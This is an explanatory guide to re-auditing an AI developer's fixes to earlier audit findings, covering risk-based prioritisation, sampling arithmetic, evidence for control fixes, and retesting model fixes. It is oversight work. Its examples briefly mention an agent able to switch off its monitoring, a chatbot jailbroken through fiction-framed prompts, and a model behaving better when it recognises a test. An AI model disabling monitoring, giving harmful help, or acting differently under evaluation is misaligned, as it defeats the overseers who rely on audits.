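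To judge the evidence that an earlier finding was fixed, an auditor can borrow a method from Redwood Research. Its reviewer assessed OpenAI's account of the chain-of-thought error under three approaches to missing information. The account looked very reasonable if the reviewer assumed that the missing information supported OpenAI, somewhat worse if the reviewer ignored claims that OpenAI had not backed with evidence, and not at all convincing if OpenAI might have selected the evidence to persuade readers. An auditor should rank a finding higher if its fix looks sound only under the most generous assumption, and can rank it lower if the fix still looks sound under the harshest.

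Weak evidence for one fix can also be a reason to doubt other fixes. When Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, METR thought it slightly more likely that the company's other experiments had undetected problems.

### A formula for ranking findings

An auditor can combine these factors in a simple formula:

priority = chance of failure × severity × chance that the check detects the failure ÷ cost in days

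The result is the severity the auditor can expect to uncover per day of work. Suppose finding A is that an agent could switch off its monitoring. The developer has probably fixed this, and a proper test would take ten days. Finding B is that staff left temporary permissions in place too long, which is less dangerous but quick to check. Finding C is that managers overruled safety reviewers before a release, and interviews would have only an even chance of showing whether they still do.

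| Finding | Chance of failure | Severity | Chance of detection | Cost in days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent could switch off monitoring | 0.1 | 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B: old permissions left in place | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.25 |
| C: managers overruled reviewers | 0.3 | 40 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 |

The most severe finding, A, comes last because it takes the most days to re-examine. Before the division by days, the order is reversed, with A scoring 8, C scoring 6 and B scoring 4.5. An auditor who always worked from the top of such a ranking could put off A at every re-audit, because there would usually be enough quick checks to fill the time. Severe findings therefore need their own rule. With A in the mandatory core, the auditor can use the formula to choose among the remaining findings, or to decide which severe ones come first if there is no time for all of them.

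Following the order strictly can uncover less expected severity than the available time allows. An auditor with 12 days who checked B and then C would use seven days, expect to uncover 10.5 points of severity, and have too little time left for A. Checking A and B would take all 12 days and uncover an expected 12.5 points.

The order also depends on guesses. If the chance that A's fix has failed were 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would score 2.4 and come first. An auditor can hardly tell these two probabilities apart for a patch that no outsider has tested. The severity figures are guesses too. The formula treats 100 as ten times as bad as 10, but labels such as "minor" and "critical" only rank findings.

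Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they identified, because numbers drawn from public information would give a false impression of precision. They left the task to people inside a developer who can see its incident history and monitoring data. A re-auditor with that access can make better estimates, but should still try a low and a high value for each uncertain input. If A's chance of failure is between 0.05 and 0.3, its priority is between 0.4 and 2.4, so the formula cannot determine its rank. The auditor should then rank it by judgement and write down the reason.

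A finding may also score low because the auditor's test for it is poor, since findings that are easy to prove score higher. C's score is halved because interviews may not reveal what managers do. If the auditor could instead compare the reviewers' written objections with the release dates, and this raised the chance of detection to 0.9 at the same cost, C would score 2.16, almost as much as B.

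## Random selection, sample sizes and a worked example

Ranking findings by risk leads an auditor to fixes that somebody already has reason to doubt. Suppose an auditor inherits 60 earlier findings about a developer. Fifteen belong to the mandatory core, and the auditor picks the five highest-ranked of the rest. The other 40 have lower risk scores, but some of those scores may be wrong.

Drawing some of the 40 at random gives each a known chance of being checked, so the developer can't safely neglect any. It also lets the auditor estimate how many of the 40 fixes have failed. The auditor can't make that estimate from the other 20 findings, because it chose them for being more dangerous or more doubtful than the rest.

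Certifiers already choose part of their sample at random. When a company runs many sites under one management system, the certifier may visit only some of them. IAS's *IAF MD1* (2021) requires the certifier to pick at least 25 per cent of the sites it visits at random and to consider the differences among sites when choosing the rest. To match that proportion, an auditor who deliberately chose 20 findings to check would add at least seven random ones.

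### When the chance of a check makes fixing pay

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to studies of arms control in the 1960s and lists auditing and environmental surveillance among their later uses.

One of the simplest concerns ticket checks on Munich's public transport, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses as an example. A passenger can pay the fare, or travel without a ticket and risk a fine. Leaving morals aside, paying is cheaper when the chance of a check times the fine exceeds the fare. For a developer deciding whether to fix a problem, the condition becomes:

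chance of a check × penalty > saving from not fixing

Suppose a proper fix would cost $200,000 in engineers' time, and the developer would be fined $1 million, the maximum in Illinois for a first violation, if an auditor found it missing. Making the fix then saves the developer money on average if the chance of a check is above 20 per cent. Drawing 10 of the 40 findings gives each a 25 per cent chance, which is enough, but drawing five gives only 12.5 per cent. If the fix cost $1.5 million, it would cost more than the fine even if a check were certain, and the state would have to raise the penalty to make fixing worthwhile.

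The condition assumes that the developer knows the chance of a check and cares only about cost, that a check always reveals a missing fix, and that the penalty always follows. If checks missed half of the missing fixes, the developer in the example would need to face a 40 per cent chance of a check. In Illinois a fine is far from certain, because a missing fix is not always a violation. Nobody can reliably quantify the embarrassment of a repeat finding either.

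The threshold is lower if a developer that fails a check must make the fix as well as pay the penalty, because it then keeps the saving only if nobody checks. Avenhaus analyses this case for a state that might break an arms control treaty. To deter a violation, the chance of detection must exceed the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. For the same developer, that is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 per cent.

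These models treat a missing fix as a deliberate choice. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from quality control, where faults arise by accident rather than strategy. An engineer who wrongly believes that a patch works has not chosen to save money by skipping the fix, so the threat of a check has less effect, though it may lead the developer to test its patches more carefully. The auditor's random checks can still find accidental failures.

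The auditor should announce how many findings they will draw. In the Munich model, if inspectors don't commit to a rate of checking, some passengers will always travel without paying. If everyone paid, the checks would catch nobody and the operator would have no reason to continue them, but without checks nobody would have a reason to pay. A believable commitment to keep checking prevents this. In a model by von Stengel (2014), an inspector spreads a few inspections over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain. An AI auditor should therefore avoid revealing when the last random check is over.

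The auditor should also make the draw after the developer has handed over its account of the fixes, and keep the selected findings secret until the checks begin. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

Repeated audits make it harder to keep the selection unpredictable. If the auditor draws 10 of the same 40 findings at random every year, each finding has a 42 per cent chance of not being drawn in three audits. Excluding findings already drawn would cover all 40 in four years, but the developer would know that a fix checked in the first year would not be randomly checked again for the next three. Certifiers accept some of this predictability when a company has too few sites to sample. European Accreditation's *Question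 46.5 IAF MD1, Sampling size* describes a rule under which they visit 30 per cent of the sites in each surveillance year and normally choose different ones the second time. An AI auditor can instead keep every finding in the draw and give those checked recently a smaller chance of selection.

### How many fixes to draw from a long list

Suppose a share f of the fixes on a very long list has failed. A fix drawn at random then works with probability 1 − f, and n such fixes all work with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is what remains:

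chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the auditor wants this chance to be at least d, then (1 − f)ⁿ must be no greater than 1 − d. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≤ ln(1 − d). Because ln(1 − f) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure when 10 per cent of fixes have failed, n must be at least 21.9, so the auditor draws 22. If only 5 per cent have failed, the auditor needs to draw 45. GAO (2026) gives the same figure in its financial audit manual, where an auditor who tests 45 items and finds no deviation can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the control fails no more than 5 per cent of the time.

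The formula assumes that a check always detects a failed fix. To allow for weaker checks, the auditor can multiply f by the chance that a check detects a failure. If 10 per cent of fixes have failed but a check detects only half of the failures, about 5 per cent of checks will show a failure, and the auditor needs to draw 45 fixes instead of 22. Improving the check may take less work than checking another 23 fixes.

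### The random share in comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield use the same calculation in their October 2026 proposal, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Auditors would select research contributions, such as a new dataset or a change to how a developer trains its models, and the people responsible would have to explain the work without help from AI. The proposal concerns current work, but its selection method could also be used for earlier findings.

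The auditors have a fixed budget of audits for each period, and each unit of the company has to give them only a limited amount of time. Within the budget, they have wide discretion and can pick a contribution because it is important or new, because automated measures suggest that people barely reviewed it, or because they have not yet audited the unit that produced it. The proposal recommends choosing some contributions at random, either overall or within each unit, so that auditors can follow trends.

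It includes this table of how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection | 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits in three months are almost certain to reveal the problem. If only one in 20 would fail, auditors need 90 audits to be equally sure, so under the proposal they rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare. The table assumes that failures are independent, meaning one does not make another more likely. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading developer, so the failure rates are only illustrations.

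The proposal also requires auditors to hold a meeting for every contribution they chose at random. If they chose a contribution by judgement, they may instead look at the evidence, decide not to hold a meeting and write a short report explaining why. Auditors who re-examine earlier findings need the same requirement, because otherwise they could discard random choices and redraw until the sample contained no awkward findings.

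Some replacements are legitimate. In GAO's example, an auditor testing whether somebody authorised each payment draws a properly voided cheque and examines another one instead. A re-auditor could likewise replace a finding about a product that the developer has withdrawn without a successor. But if the developer cannot produce the evidence for a fix and the auditor has no other way to check it, an auditor following GAO's approach would count the fix as a failure, which would keep the developer from improving its results by losing records.

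### Drawing from a short list

The long-list formula treats every draw as if it came from the full list. GAO's table, for instance, assumes more than 5,000 items. On a list of 40, each working fix that the auditor draws leaves fewer working fixes behind, so the chance that the next one has failed goes up. Suppose four of the 40 fixes have failed. The chance that the first fix drawn works is 36/40. If it does, the chance for the second is 35/39, and for the third 34/38. Five draws therefore all produce working fixes with probability:

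36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 = 0.57

This leaves a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. In general, if r of M fixes have failed and the auditor draws n without putting any back:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − [(M − r)/M × (M − r − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − r − n + 1)/(M − n + 1)]

Ten draws give a 70 per cent chance of finding a failure, and 17 draws give a 90 per cent chance. The long-list formula gives 22 draws for a 90 per cent chance, so an auditor who used it on this list would make five unnecessary checks.

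The difference is greater when there are fewer failures. If only one of the 40 fixes has failed, the chance of finding it equals the share of the list that the auditor checks, so a 90 per cent chance requires 36 checks. The long-list formula gives 91, more than twice the number of fixes on the list.

Nuclear inspectors must look for a single failure of this kind. Avenhaus and Krieger describe European stores where sealed casks hold used reactor fuel. Each fuel element contains roughly enough plutonium to make a nuclear weapon possible, so one broken seal matters. In a store with 100 casks, inspectors who want a five-in-six chance of finding one broken seal must check 84 seals, which takes seven hours at five minutes per seal.

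An AI auditor can rarely check a fix in five minutes, so random samples are usually small and likely to miss the one failed fix that could cause a catastrophe. This is another reason to put every severe finding in the mandatory core. Random selection is much better for detecting that a developer's fixes often fail.

### Drawing from each part of the list

A simple random draw can miss a whole subject. Suppose 20 of the 40 findings concern safeguards, 12 concern company practices and eight concern model behaviour. A draw of 10 has an 8 per cent chance of containing nothing about model behaviour. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Drawing five, three and two findings from these groups would be proportional to their sizes and guarantee that the auditor checked some of each.

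The auditor can also draw more findings from a group where failures seem likely. Suppose the auditor makes only 10 checks, drawing eight findings about safeguards and one from each of the other groups. If all four failed fixes concern safeguards, the chance of finding at least one rises to 90 per cent. But if all four concern company practices, the chance falls to 33 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the auditor had drawn three from that group.

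Deterrence can also justify checking some findings at a higher rate than others. Avenhaus reports from work on arms control that inspection effort has to be higher where a violation would be more profitable. A developer saves more by skipping an expensive rebuild of its monitoring system than by skipping a change to a form, so the rebuild should be more likely to be checked.

An auditor who checks a larger share of some groups than others has to allow for this when estimating the total number of failures. Suppose two of the eight safeguard fixes checked have failed and the fixes checked from the other groups work. Two in eight implies about five failures among the 20 safeguard fixes, and the auditor found none elsewhere, so the better estimate for the whole list of 40 is about five. Applying the overall rate of two in 10 to the whole list would give eight, which is too high because the auditor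 checked a larger share of the safeguard fixes.

Checking a few findings from every group doesn't support a firm conclusion about any one group. If the auditor checks two of the eight fixes for model behaviour and both work, the auditor can be 90 per cent confident only that no more than five of the eight failed. GAO requires a separate sample for each of an organisation's sites when the sites are separate enough to need separate conclusions. A re-auditor who wanted a conclusion about every group would need many more checks, and might as well examine every finding in a group of eight.

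### What a clean sample proves

The auditor doesn't know that four of the 40 fixes have failed, so the table shows both the chance of finding a failure if there are four and what the auditor could conclude if every sampled fix worked.

| Fixes drawn from the 40 | Chance of finding at least one failure if four have failed | Most failures consistent with a clean sample, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
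| 5 | 43% | 13 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 |
| 17 | 90% | 3 |
| 22 | 97% | 2 |

The last column follows from the short-list formula. If seven of the 40 fixes had failed, a sample of 10 would include none of the failures 11 per cent of the time. If eight had failed, that would happen less than 8 per cent of the time. An auditor who finds 10 working fixes can therefore say, with 90 per cent confidence, that no more than seven of the 40 have failed. This rules out a developer that routinely announces fixes and doesn't make them, but there could still be up to seven failures among the 30 fixes that the auditor did not check.

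If four fixes have failed, a sample of 10 has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This is not the chance that fewer than four have failed when the sample is clean, which also depends on how likely failures seemed beforehand. An auditor who had thought that either none or exactly four had failed, with equal probability, should put the chance of four at about 23 per cent after a clean sample. An auditor who already had strong reasons to suspect four failures should put it higher.

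A clean sample is weaker evidence when checks can miss failed fixes. If each check has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a failed fix, 10 checks have only a 60 per cent chance of revealing at least one of four failures. Failures can also share a cause. For example, if one team made most of the fixes, the fixes are more likely to have all worked or to have failed in large numbers, so the auditor should rely less on a guess that failures are rare. The short-list figures don't assume that failures are independent, because they depend only on the number of failed fixes and on random selection.

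The auditor must also keep the results for the random sample apart from those for the 20 chosen findings. Suppose six of the chosen fixes have failed but all 10 random ones work. Combining the results gives a failure rate of 20 per cent, which describes neither group. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends the same separation in reports on its audits.

The auditor can use results from the chosen findings to help decide how many others to draw at random. For tests of compliance with laws and contracts, GAO suggests 80 per cent confidence if an organisation's controls appear effective and 95 per cent if they don't, which raises the minimum sample from 32 to 58 items. The auditor could finish the mandatory checks first, then draw 10 of the 40 if all 15 mandatory fixes work and 17 if several have failed. The auditor should write down this rule before starting,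 so that neither side can argue for a more convenient number later.

### When one failure should widen the sample

Suppose one of the 10 random fixes has failed. The simplest estimate is that four of the 40 have failed. At 90 per cent confidence the number could be as high as 12, including 11 of the 30 fixes the auditor did not check. One failure could therefore reflect a small problem or a widespread one, and its cause is the best guide to which. GAO requires auditors to investigate the cause of every deviation, and mentions changes in key staff and human error as possible causes.

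If an engineer accidentally restored an old setting on one tool, the auditor should check the other fixes that involve that tool and can leave the rest alone. If a team marked findings as closed whenever somebody reported a change, without testing the change, the problem could affect every finding it closed. Suppose the team closed 12 of the 30 unchecked findings. The auditor should examine those 12 before selecting any more at random, because most of a random sample would be fixes by other teams.

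A false record calls for a wider search than an honest mistake does. If the developer recorded a test that nobody carried out, the auditor should check every fix that relies on records from the same source, including fixes for findings that ranked low because of those records.

If the auditor cannot find the cause of the failure, or if the cause could affect any of the 40 fixes, it makes sense to extend the random sample to estimate how many have failed, but not to cancel out the failure. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before they enlarge a sample in the hope of an acceptable result, and not to judge the larger sample by the original table. That table accepts no deviations in 45 items or one in 78. Suppose an auditor tests 45 items, finds one deviation, tests another 33 and accepts the control if those are all clean. If the control really fails 5 per cent of the time,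 this second chance to pass raises the probability of wrongly accepting it from 10 to 14 per cent.

FDA's *Sampling Plans* gave inspectors of medical device makers a table for deciding how many records to check. An inspector who found no problems in 11 records, one in 17 or two in 22 could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 30 per cent of all the records had a problem. FDA added that no number of violations was "acceptable", and a re-auditor should similarly report a failed fix even if the estimated failure rate is low. FDA also let inspectors review every record if there were about 30 or fewer, but checking 30 fixes usually takes far longer than reading 30 records.

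FDA wrote those tables for a regulation that it replaced in February 2026 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2026). FDA investigators now choose what to examine based on the risks at each firm instead of using standardised sampling, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection*. The change doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it somewhat supports choosing most of an auditor's checks by risk and only a small share at random.

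## Checking fixes to company practices and controls

After choosing which fixes to check, an auditor has to decide what evidence to collect for each. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a senior safety officer to sign a risk review before staff start using a new model inside the company. An earlier audit found that engineers had deployed one model nine days before the officer signed. The developer then added an approval step to its deployment software, which should now block a deployment unless someone enters the number of a signed review. In the six months between that change and the re-audit, the developer deployed 12 new models or versions internally.

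The auditor needs to know whether the approval step exists, whether staff followed it in all 12 deployments, and whether it would stop a deployment that lacked approval.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The weakest evidence is management's statement that it has fixed the problem. The auditor can get this by email, and it gives them specific claims to test about what the developer changed, when, and who is responsible. But the manager who signs the statement may only be repeating what an engineering team said, so the statement alone can't establish any of these points.

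Documents are slightly better, because in a few hours the auditor can read the revised policy, the engineers' record of the software change and the training slides, and learn that somebody designed the step and when. But a company can write a policy and never follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out several ways for an outsider to check whether an AI developer follows its own framework. The least demanding relies on sources such as public statements and organisation charts. An auditor could learn from these who is supposed to sign a risk review, but not whether that person signed one.

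Auditors can learn how the policy works in practice by interviewing the engineers who deploy models. Each interview might take an hour for both the auditor and the engineer. Engineers asked about the policy may simply recite it, so it helps to ask what happened the last time a review was late. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, but warn that some will censor themselves. If several engineers separately describe the same way around the approval step, it probably exists, but there may be one even if nobody mentions it, because the engineers may not know of it or may not want to say.

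The auditor can also watch a deployment, which shows that the step existed and that at least one engineer followed it that day. With about two deployments a month, the auditor may have to wait two weeks to see one. Homewood and colleagues also cite research showing that employees often perform better when they expect an audit, so an observed deployment is a poor guide to the 12 that nobody watched.

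For those 12, the auditor needs records. They can check every deployment, perhaps in two days, though on a longer list they would draw a sample. For each one, they compare the time the officer signed with the time the model first answered a request from staff. The list of deployments should come from the logs of the servers that run the models, because the approval software would have no record of a deployment that bypassed it.

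Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a safety framework into specific controls before checking each one. The auditor also has to define "deployment". Otherwise, engineers could use a model for a week under the label "testing", and the officer's signature would still come before the official deployment date. Even a signature that comes on time proves only that the officer approved the review. If the officer signed long reviews within minutes of receiving them, the auditor should doubt that anybody read them.

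The strongest evidence usually comes from repeating the procedure. The auditor can go through the material behind two or three of the signed reviews and see whether they would have approved the deployment. They can also ask an engineer to try to deploy a harmless test model without an approval number, and watch whether the software blocks it. This test could take several days, because the developer has to set it up safely. The result may mislead if the developer uses a test copy of the software with different settings, or if the auditor tries only the normal route. An emergency override, an administrator's account or an older deployment tool might still let a model through.

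No single method is enough for this finding. All 12 deployments may have had approval only because nobody attempted one without it, so the software might still not block an unapproved deployment. Even if the software blocks the test model, staff may have bypassed it for some of the 12. The auditor can confirm that the step exists by reading the settings on the live system, and that staff followed it by comparing the 12 signatures with the server logs. To check whether it stops unapproved deployments, they can attempt some through every route they know of. Logs showing that the software blocked a real engineer during the six months would be especially good evidence, since nobody staged the attempt.

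The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, has a standard for retesting a single weakness in this way. Under *AS 6115*, a company can ask an auditor to report on whether a serious weakness in its financial controls still exists. The auditor must test both the design and the operation of the repaired control, and consider whether the person who performs it has the authority and qualifications to do it well. At the AI developer, that means asking whether the safety officer could really refuse to sign, and whether they ever have.

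The auditor doesn't need all this evidence for every finding. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* tells auditors to obtain more persuasive evidence where they judge the risk to be higher. An AI auditor might check only documents and a few records for minor findings, and keep the attempted deployments for severe ones.

### What happened when inspectors accepted a plan as proof

US nursing homes give some indication of what happens when inspectors rely on the weakest kinds of evidence. Homes that take part in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid must meet federal standards. State agencies inspect them under an agreement with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). When inspectors find a failure (a "deficiency"), the home normally submits a plan to correct it. For all but the mildest deficiencies, the state must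 verify the correction before it certifies that the home complies.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) summarises audits of nine state agencies. For each state, the auditors randomly sampled 100 deficiencies, 70 less serious and 30 more serious, from one year between 2012 and 2016. They then looked in the state's files for evidence that it had verified the corrections. Missouri and Oregon had done so as required. The table shows the results for the other seven states.

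| Deficiencies | Number sampled | No sufficient evidence of verification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 490 | 294 | 60% |
| More serious | 210 | 32 | 15% |
| All | 700 | 326 | 47% |

These figures count missing evidence, so they don't show how many corrections had failed. The estimated share of corrections that a state had not properly verified also varied widely across states, from 5 to 92 per cent.

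Six of the seven states routinely accepted a nursing home's correction plan as confirmation that it had corrected a less serious deficiency. In one case, an assistant had physically restrained a resident. The home's plan said it had dismissed the assistant and retrained its staff, but the state had no record of the dismissal and no sign-in sheets from the training. CMS's guidance was inconsistent. It told the auditors in 2013 that it relied on states to gather enough information to show that a home had corrected a deficiency, but later said a plan alone could be enough for less serious ones. Three states also had technical problems with their records, such as deleted files and a failed upload.

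Inspectors had to return to the home to verify that more serious deficiencies had been corrected, but could check many of the others by mail or telephone. This may help explain why evidence was missing much less often for the serious ones, though states may also take more care over serious problems in general. Officials in four of the six states said that if a home had both kinds of deficiency, inspectors would check both on the same visit. An AI auditor on site for a severe finding could likewise check some minor ones with little extra work.

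CMS agreed with the recommendations, but three years later HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) still cited the problem as a reason to review how CMS oversees the states. In January 2026, CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) announced new instructions for inspectors, including a change to the guidance on correction plans in response to a recommendation from the inspector general.

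CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026), issued in June, requires states to obtain evidence that a nursing home has corrected each deficiency before they accept its plan of correction as confirmation. States must also record whether the inspector visited the home and what evidence the inspector reviewed. Checking whether states follow the new instructions would require another sample of files.

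The June manual also requires inspectors to return to the home if they originally found substandard care, actual harm, or an immediate danger of serious injury or death. They can review corrections of less serious problems on paper if they don't need to see the care itself. States may still choose to visit, and CMS notes that a visit may be necessary for repeat deficiencies, which can indicate a wider problem.

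An AI auditor could adopt a similar rule. They would test the fix on the developer's live systems if a finding was severe or repeated. For minor findings they could rely on records, but never on the developer's plan alone.

### How long a fix has to run

An auditor can't properly test a new practice on the day it starts, because staff have had no chance to skip it. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a repaired control over an "adequate" period but sets no minimum length. The time needed depends partly on how often the control operates. Auditors can quickly gather evidence about a daily check, but they can usually test a check on the quarterly accounts only at the end of a quarter. *Key Considerations in Material Weakness Remediation*, a guide for companies, says that staff must perform a repaired control consistently for a sustained period before anyone can assess how well it works.

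For the approval step, the number of deployments therefore matters more than the number of weeks. Suppose staff skip the step one time in ten, independently for each deployment. There would then be a 28 per cent chance of finding no skipped approvals in 12 deployments. The auditor can be sure what happened in the 12 they checked, but much less sure about the next 12. To have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one skipped approval, they would need to check 22 deployments, which would take 11 months at two a month.

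The circumstances of each deployment matter too. If engineers deployed the original model early in a rush to match a competitor, 12 routine updates are weak evidence of what they would do in the next rush. The auditor and the developer could agree in advance on a minimum track record, such as three months and six deployments, including one major release, though these numbers are a matter of judgement. Until the developer reaches the minimum, the auditor can report that the step exists and blocks unapproved attempts, but not that staff follow it reliably.

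A change to the control restarts the count. If the developer replaced its deployment software at the end of the fifth month, only about two of the 12 deployments would be evidence about the new version.

### Checking the cause and looking for the same fault elsewhere

The auditor also needs to know why engineers deployed the model early. If they didn't know the rule, the approval step should solve the problem. If the only officer who could sign was on leave, the step would delay deployment, and staff might look for a way around it unless the developer also appointed a deputy. If a manager told the engineers to go ahead, that manager may be able to order an override.

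The auditor can test the developer's explanation by reading the messages that the engineers, the officer and their managers sent before and during those nine days, and then asking whether the new step would have stopped that deployment, given the same people and deadline.

PCAOB has managers define the objective that a repaired control should achieve. The managers and the auditor must both be satisfied that the weakness would no longer exist if the company achieved it. "The software requires a review number" would be a poor objective for the AI developer, because engineers could type in a number from an old review. "Nobody uses a new model before the officer signs its risk review" is better. The auditor then examines every control needed to achieve the objective, including those the developer hasn't changed, such as limits on who can have an administrator account.

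Some weaknesses affect so many objectives that managers and auditors struggle to list every objective affected. The PCAOB's example is an ineffective control environment, roughly the attitudes and discipline that senior managers establish. The PCAOB recommends addressing such a weakness in the full annual audit. If managers at the AI developer routinely overrule safety staff, testing one approval step isn't enough to close the finding. The auditor should also look at other decisions those managers made.

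Even when a fix addresses the cause, the same fault may exist in places the earlier auditor did not check. CMS requires a nursing home's plan to explain how the home will find other residents the same failure could affect. HHS's *LTCSP Interim Revisit Instructions* tell returning inspectors to choose three residents for each deficiency, if possible. The sample should include both residents from the original finding and others who had the same problem but whose cases nobody investigated.

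An AI auditor could similarly check the team that deployed the model early and two teams that the earlier audit didn't cover. They should also look for deployments that don't go through the approval software, for example on computers reserved for research. If another team has deployed a model without a signed review since the fix, the finding should stay open. Likewise, if inspectors find the same or a similar failure in a nursing home after the date by which the home claims to have corrected it, and the state has not yet certified the home, CMS considers it reasonable to assume the home never corrected the original.

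Auditors should also check that retraining reached the people involved in the original failure. When inspectors review training records, CMS tells them to confirm that the staff responsible attended, unless they have left. A developer could train 200 engineers in the new procedure without including the three who deployed the model early.

### When the developer refuses access

If the developer won't let the auditor see the server logs, it may have a good reason. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data from the bank Capital One. The auditor should therefore first look for a safer way to get the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The developer could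 also search the logs itself while the auditor watches, and reveal only the date each model was first used.

If the developer refuses these options too, the auditor should record what they asked for, the reason the developer gave, and that they could not verify whether staff followed the step. They may still be able to confirm the other two points, that the step exists and that it blocks unapproved deployments, so each of the three needs its own result.

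The developer should bear the consequences of missing evidence. Under the PCAOB's standard, if managers haven't supported their claim that a weakness is gone with sufficient evidence, the auditor can't complete the engagement, and the company gets no opinion confirming the claim. CMS keeps any penalties on a nursing home in place until somebody verifies that the home complies, or until CMS or the state ends the home's participation in the programmes.

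A developer that refuses to share logs with the auditor may withhold them from every outsider, so the refusal doesn't prove that the fix has failed. Recording the fix as a failure could send engineers to repair something that works. But if the developer has no adequate grounds for refusing, the auditor has more reason to doubt the fix and can give the finding higher priority at the next re-audit.

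Recording an unverified fix as "fixed" would be a worse mistake. Suppose an auditor tries to check 20 fixes, finds that 12 work and two have failed, and can't get access to the other six. Counting those six as fixed gives the developer a success rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could be as low as 60 per cent. Readers can see that range only if the auditor lists the six separately. Counting them as fixed would also let a developer with a weak fix get a better result by refusing access than by allowing the check.

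## Checking fixes to AI models and their safeguards

When a finding concerns a model's behaviour, the auditor can test the model directly instead of relying on records. Suppose a chatbot refused an earlier auditor's plain requests for help with a dangerous experiment, but when the auditor wrote 50 prompts that framed the request as fiction, it gave harmful help in response to 20. The developer then retrained the model, added a filter that screens its answers, and closed the finding.

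The re-auditor should start by rerunning the same 50 prompts. This takes little time, and if the fix fails on them, no further testing is needed to show that it doesn't work. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) describes an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft patched in 2019, after attackers had begun exploiting it. The code that demonstrated the flaw still worked after the patch.

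If the chatbot now refuses all 50 prompts, the auditor has learned much less. The developer may have trained the model on those prompts, or fixed only its responses to requests framed as fiction. The model may recognise the prompts as a test and behave better than usual. The auditor may have tested a different version from the one customers use. Even if none of this happened, the fix may have made the model worse in ways that the 50 prompts don't measure.

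### An early re-audit of AI vendors

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 the researchers tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. All three services made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

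Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. For comparison, they added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the share of faces that each service got wrong, and the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
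|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |

The three companies had improved most where the first audit found the most errors. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM had fixed only part of the problem, since its service still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

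The results for Amazon and Kairos don't show that the first audit caused the improvement. The two companies performed in 2018 much as the other three had in 2017, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also had particular reasons for picking them. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had affected it too, and Amazon was promoting its face recognition to the police. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii might have released better versions without the audit. To isolate the effect of an audit, researchers would have to test many companies, publish the results for a randomly chosen half, and then test them all again.

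The re-audit also shows that a measured error rate can depend heavily on the scoring rule. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, whereas the auditors had counted every answer. A re-auditor who accepts a developer's own retest should therefore check that it used the original scoring rule.

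The companies had not received the photographs, but the first audit had described how to assemble the set, so a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures. The improvement also may not have extended to other uses of face analysis. The National Institute of Standards and Technology later found much higher error rates for Asian and African American faces in a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

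### Keeping part of the test secret

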